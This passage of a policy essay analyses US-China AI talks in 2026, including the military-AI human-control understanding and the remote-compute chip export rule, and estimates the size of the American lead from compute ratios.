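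Trump rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended. He told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL reported that three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals.

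These remarks are some evidence against the theory that a lead helps cooperation, because the US president gave the lead as his reason for refusing. He might have refused anyway, since he also called fears about AI a hoax. Another president might see the same lead as a chance to negotiate.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump sounded more open to an agreement. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they hadn't discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding on AI in war. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These descriptions don't quite match, because a drone that chose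 its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might well be allowed under the second. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the official report of the meeting, which includes Xi's general call for coordination and human control but nothing about minimum guardrails or military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described but don't confirm it. President Biden got a firmer result in November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts.

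None of the 2026 agreements is legally binding. Both governments confirmed the dialogue, the incident channel and the work on crisis communications, but the two November understandings rest on what Trump and Bessent said on American television. Bessent said AI competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. He may be right, since both countries can keep a human in charge of missile strikes without falling behind.

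A lead of several months was evidently enough for a hotline. It is unclear from the talks whether a longer lead would get inspections or limits on development, because neither side is known to have proposed any. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that because they value AI for competition, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A longer lead might make China offer more, but judging by September, it could also make Washington less interested in the offer.

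### Whether the lead can be widened

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to close a large gap in its chip controls. The controls had covered sales of chips but not remote access, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy at home. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. The new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

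Chinese labs can still try to rent overseas computing power through front companies, or in amounts too small to count as significant, so much depends on enforcement. If enforcement works, the first effect will probably be that they release models more slowly. Moonshot reportedly expects the wait between its major models to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Slower releases alone wouldn't produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, though. The present range of four to nine months is roughly what would result if each leading Chinese model arrived four months behind the frontier and the next one came five months later. If that wait doubled to ten months and new models still arrived four months behind, the gap would range from four to 14 months and average nine, compared with six and a half now. Even that would require the rule to slow every leading Chinese lab about as much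 as Moonshot, because a lab with enough chips in China could release a competitive model sooner.

Another way to estimate the effect is from the amount of compute. Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven times. Anthropic cites a study that expects it to be about 11 times if the United States tightens its controls. Epoch AI has found that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If capability depended on compute alone, the lag in months would be

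12 × log(compute ratio) / log(4.5).

That gives about 15 months for a ratio of seven and 19 for a ratio of 11. The two ratios come from different counts, and national totals are only a rough guide to what each country's best lab can use. Still, the actual gap is six or seven months, less than half of 15, presumably because Chinese labs distil American models, read published research and use their chips efficiently. If these practices keep closing the same share of the gap, tighter chip controls would extend the lead only to about eight months. If Chinese labs could no longer do any of these things, the lead could reach 19 months.

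Anthropic's range is therefore about what one would expect if Chinese labs had to rely on their own chips and ideas, though no rule will stop their researchers from reading papers. Measures against distillation may matter more for reaching that range than the chip rule does, but Anthropic notes that distilling a model effectively also takes compute.

Beijing is making the shortage worse. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent said few orders have come in because China is trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reports. Chinese companies probably want more American chips. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

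Critics of the controls argue that they speed up that progress, and the weak demand for H200s gives them some support. If Chinese buyers hold back even when Washington allows a sale, the controls may have done lasting damage to Nvidia's position. But weak demand also undercuts many critics' preferred remedy of selling China more chips to keep it dependent on American ones, because dependence is hard to restore once buyers have decided to do without them.

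China may not be able to do without American chips for some years. Bessent thinks its chips are "probably many years behind". According to the analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites, Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. A breakthrough in chipmaking machines could change that, but for the rest of this decade the export controls look more likely to widen the US lead than to shrink it. As Chinese chips improve after that, Beijing will give up less in return for American ones. If Washington ever means to trade chips for an agreement on AI, it will probably get better terms in the next few years than in the 2030s.
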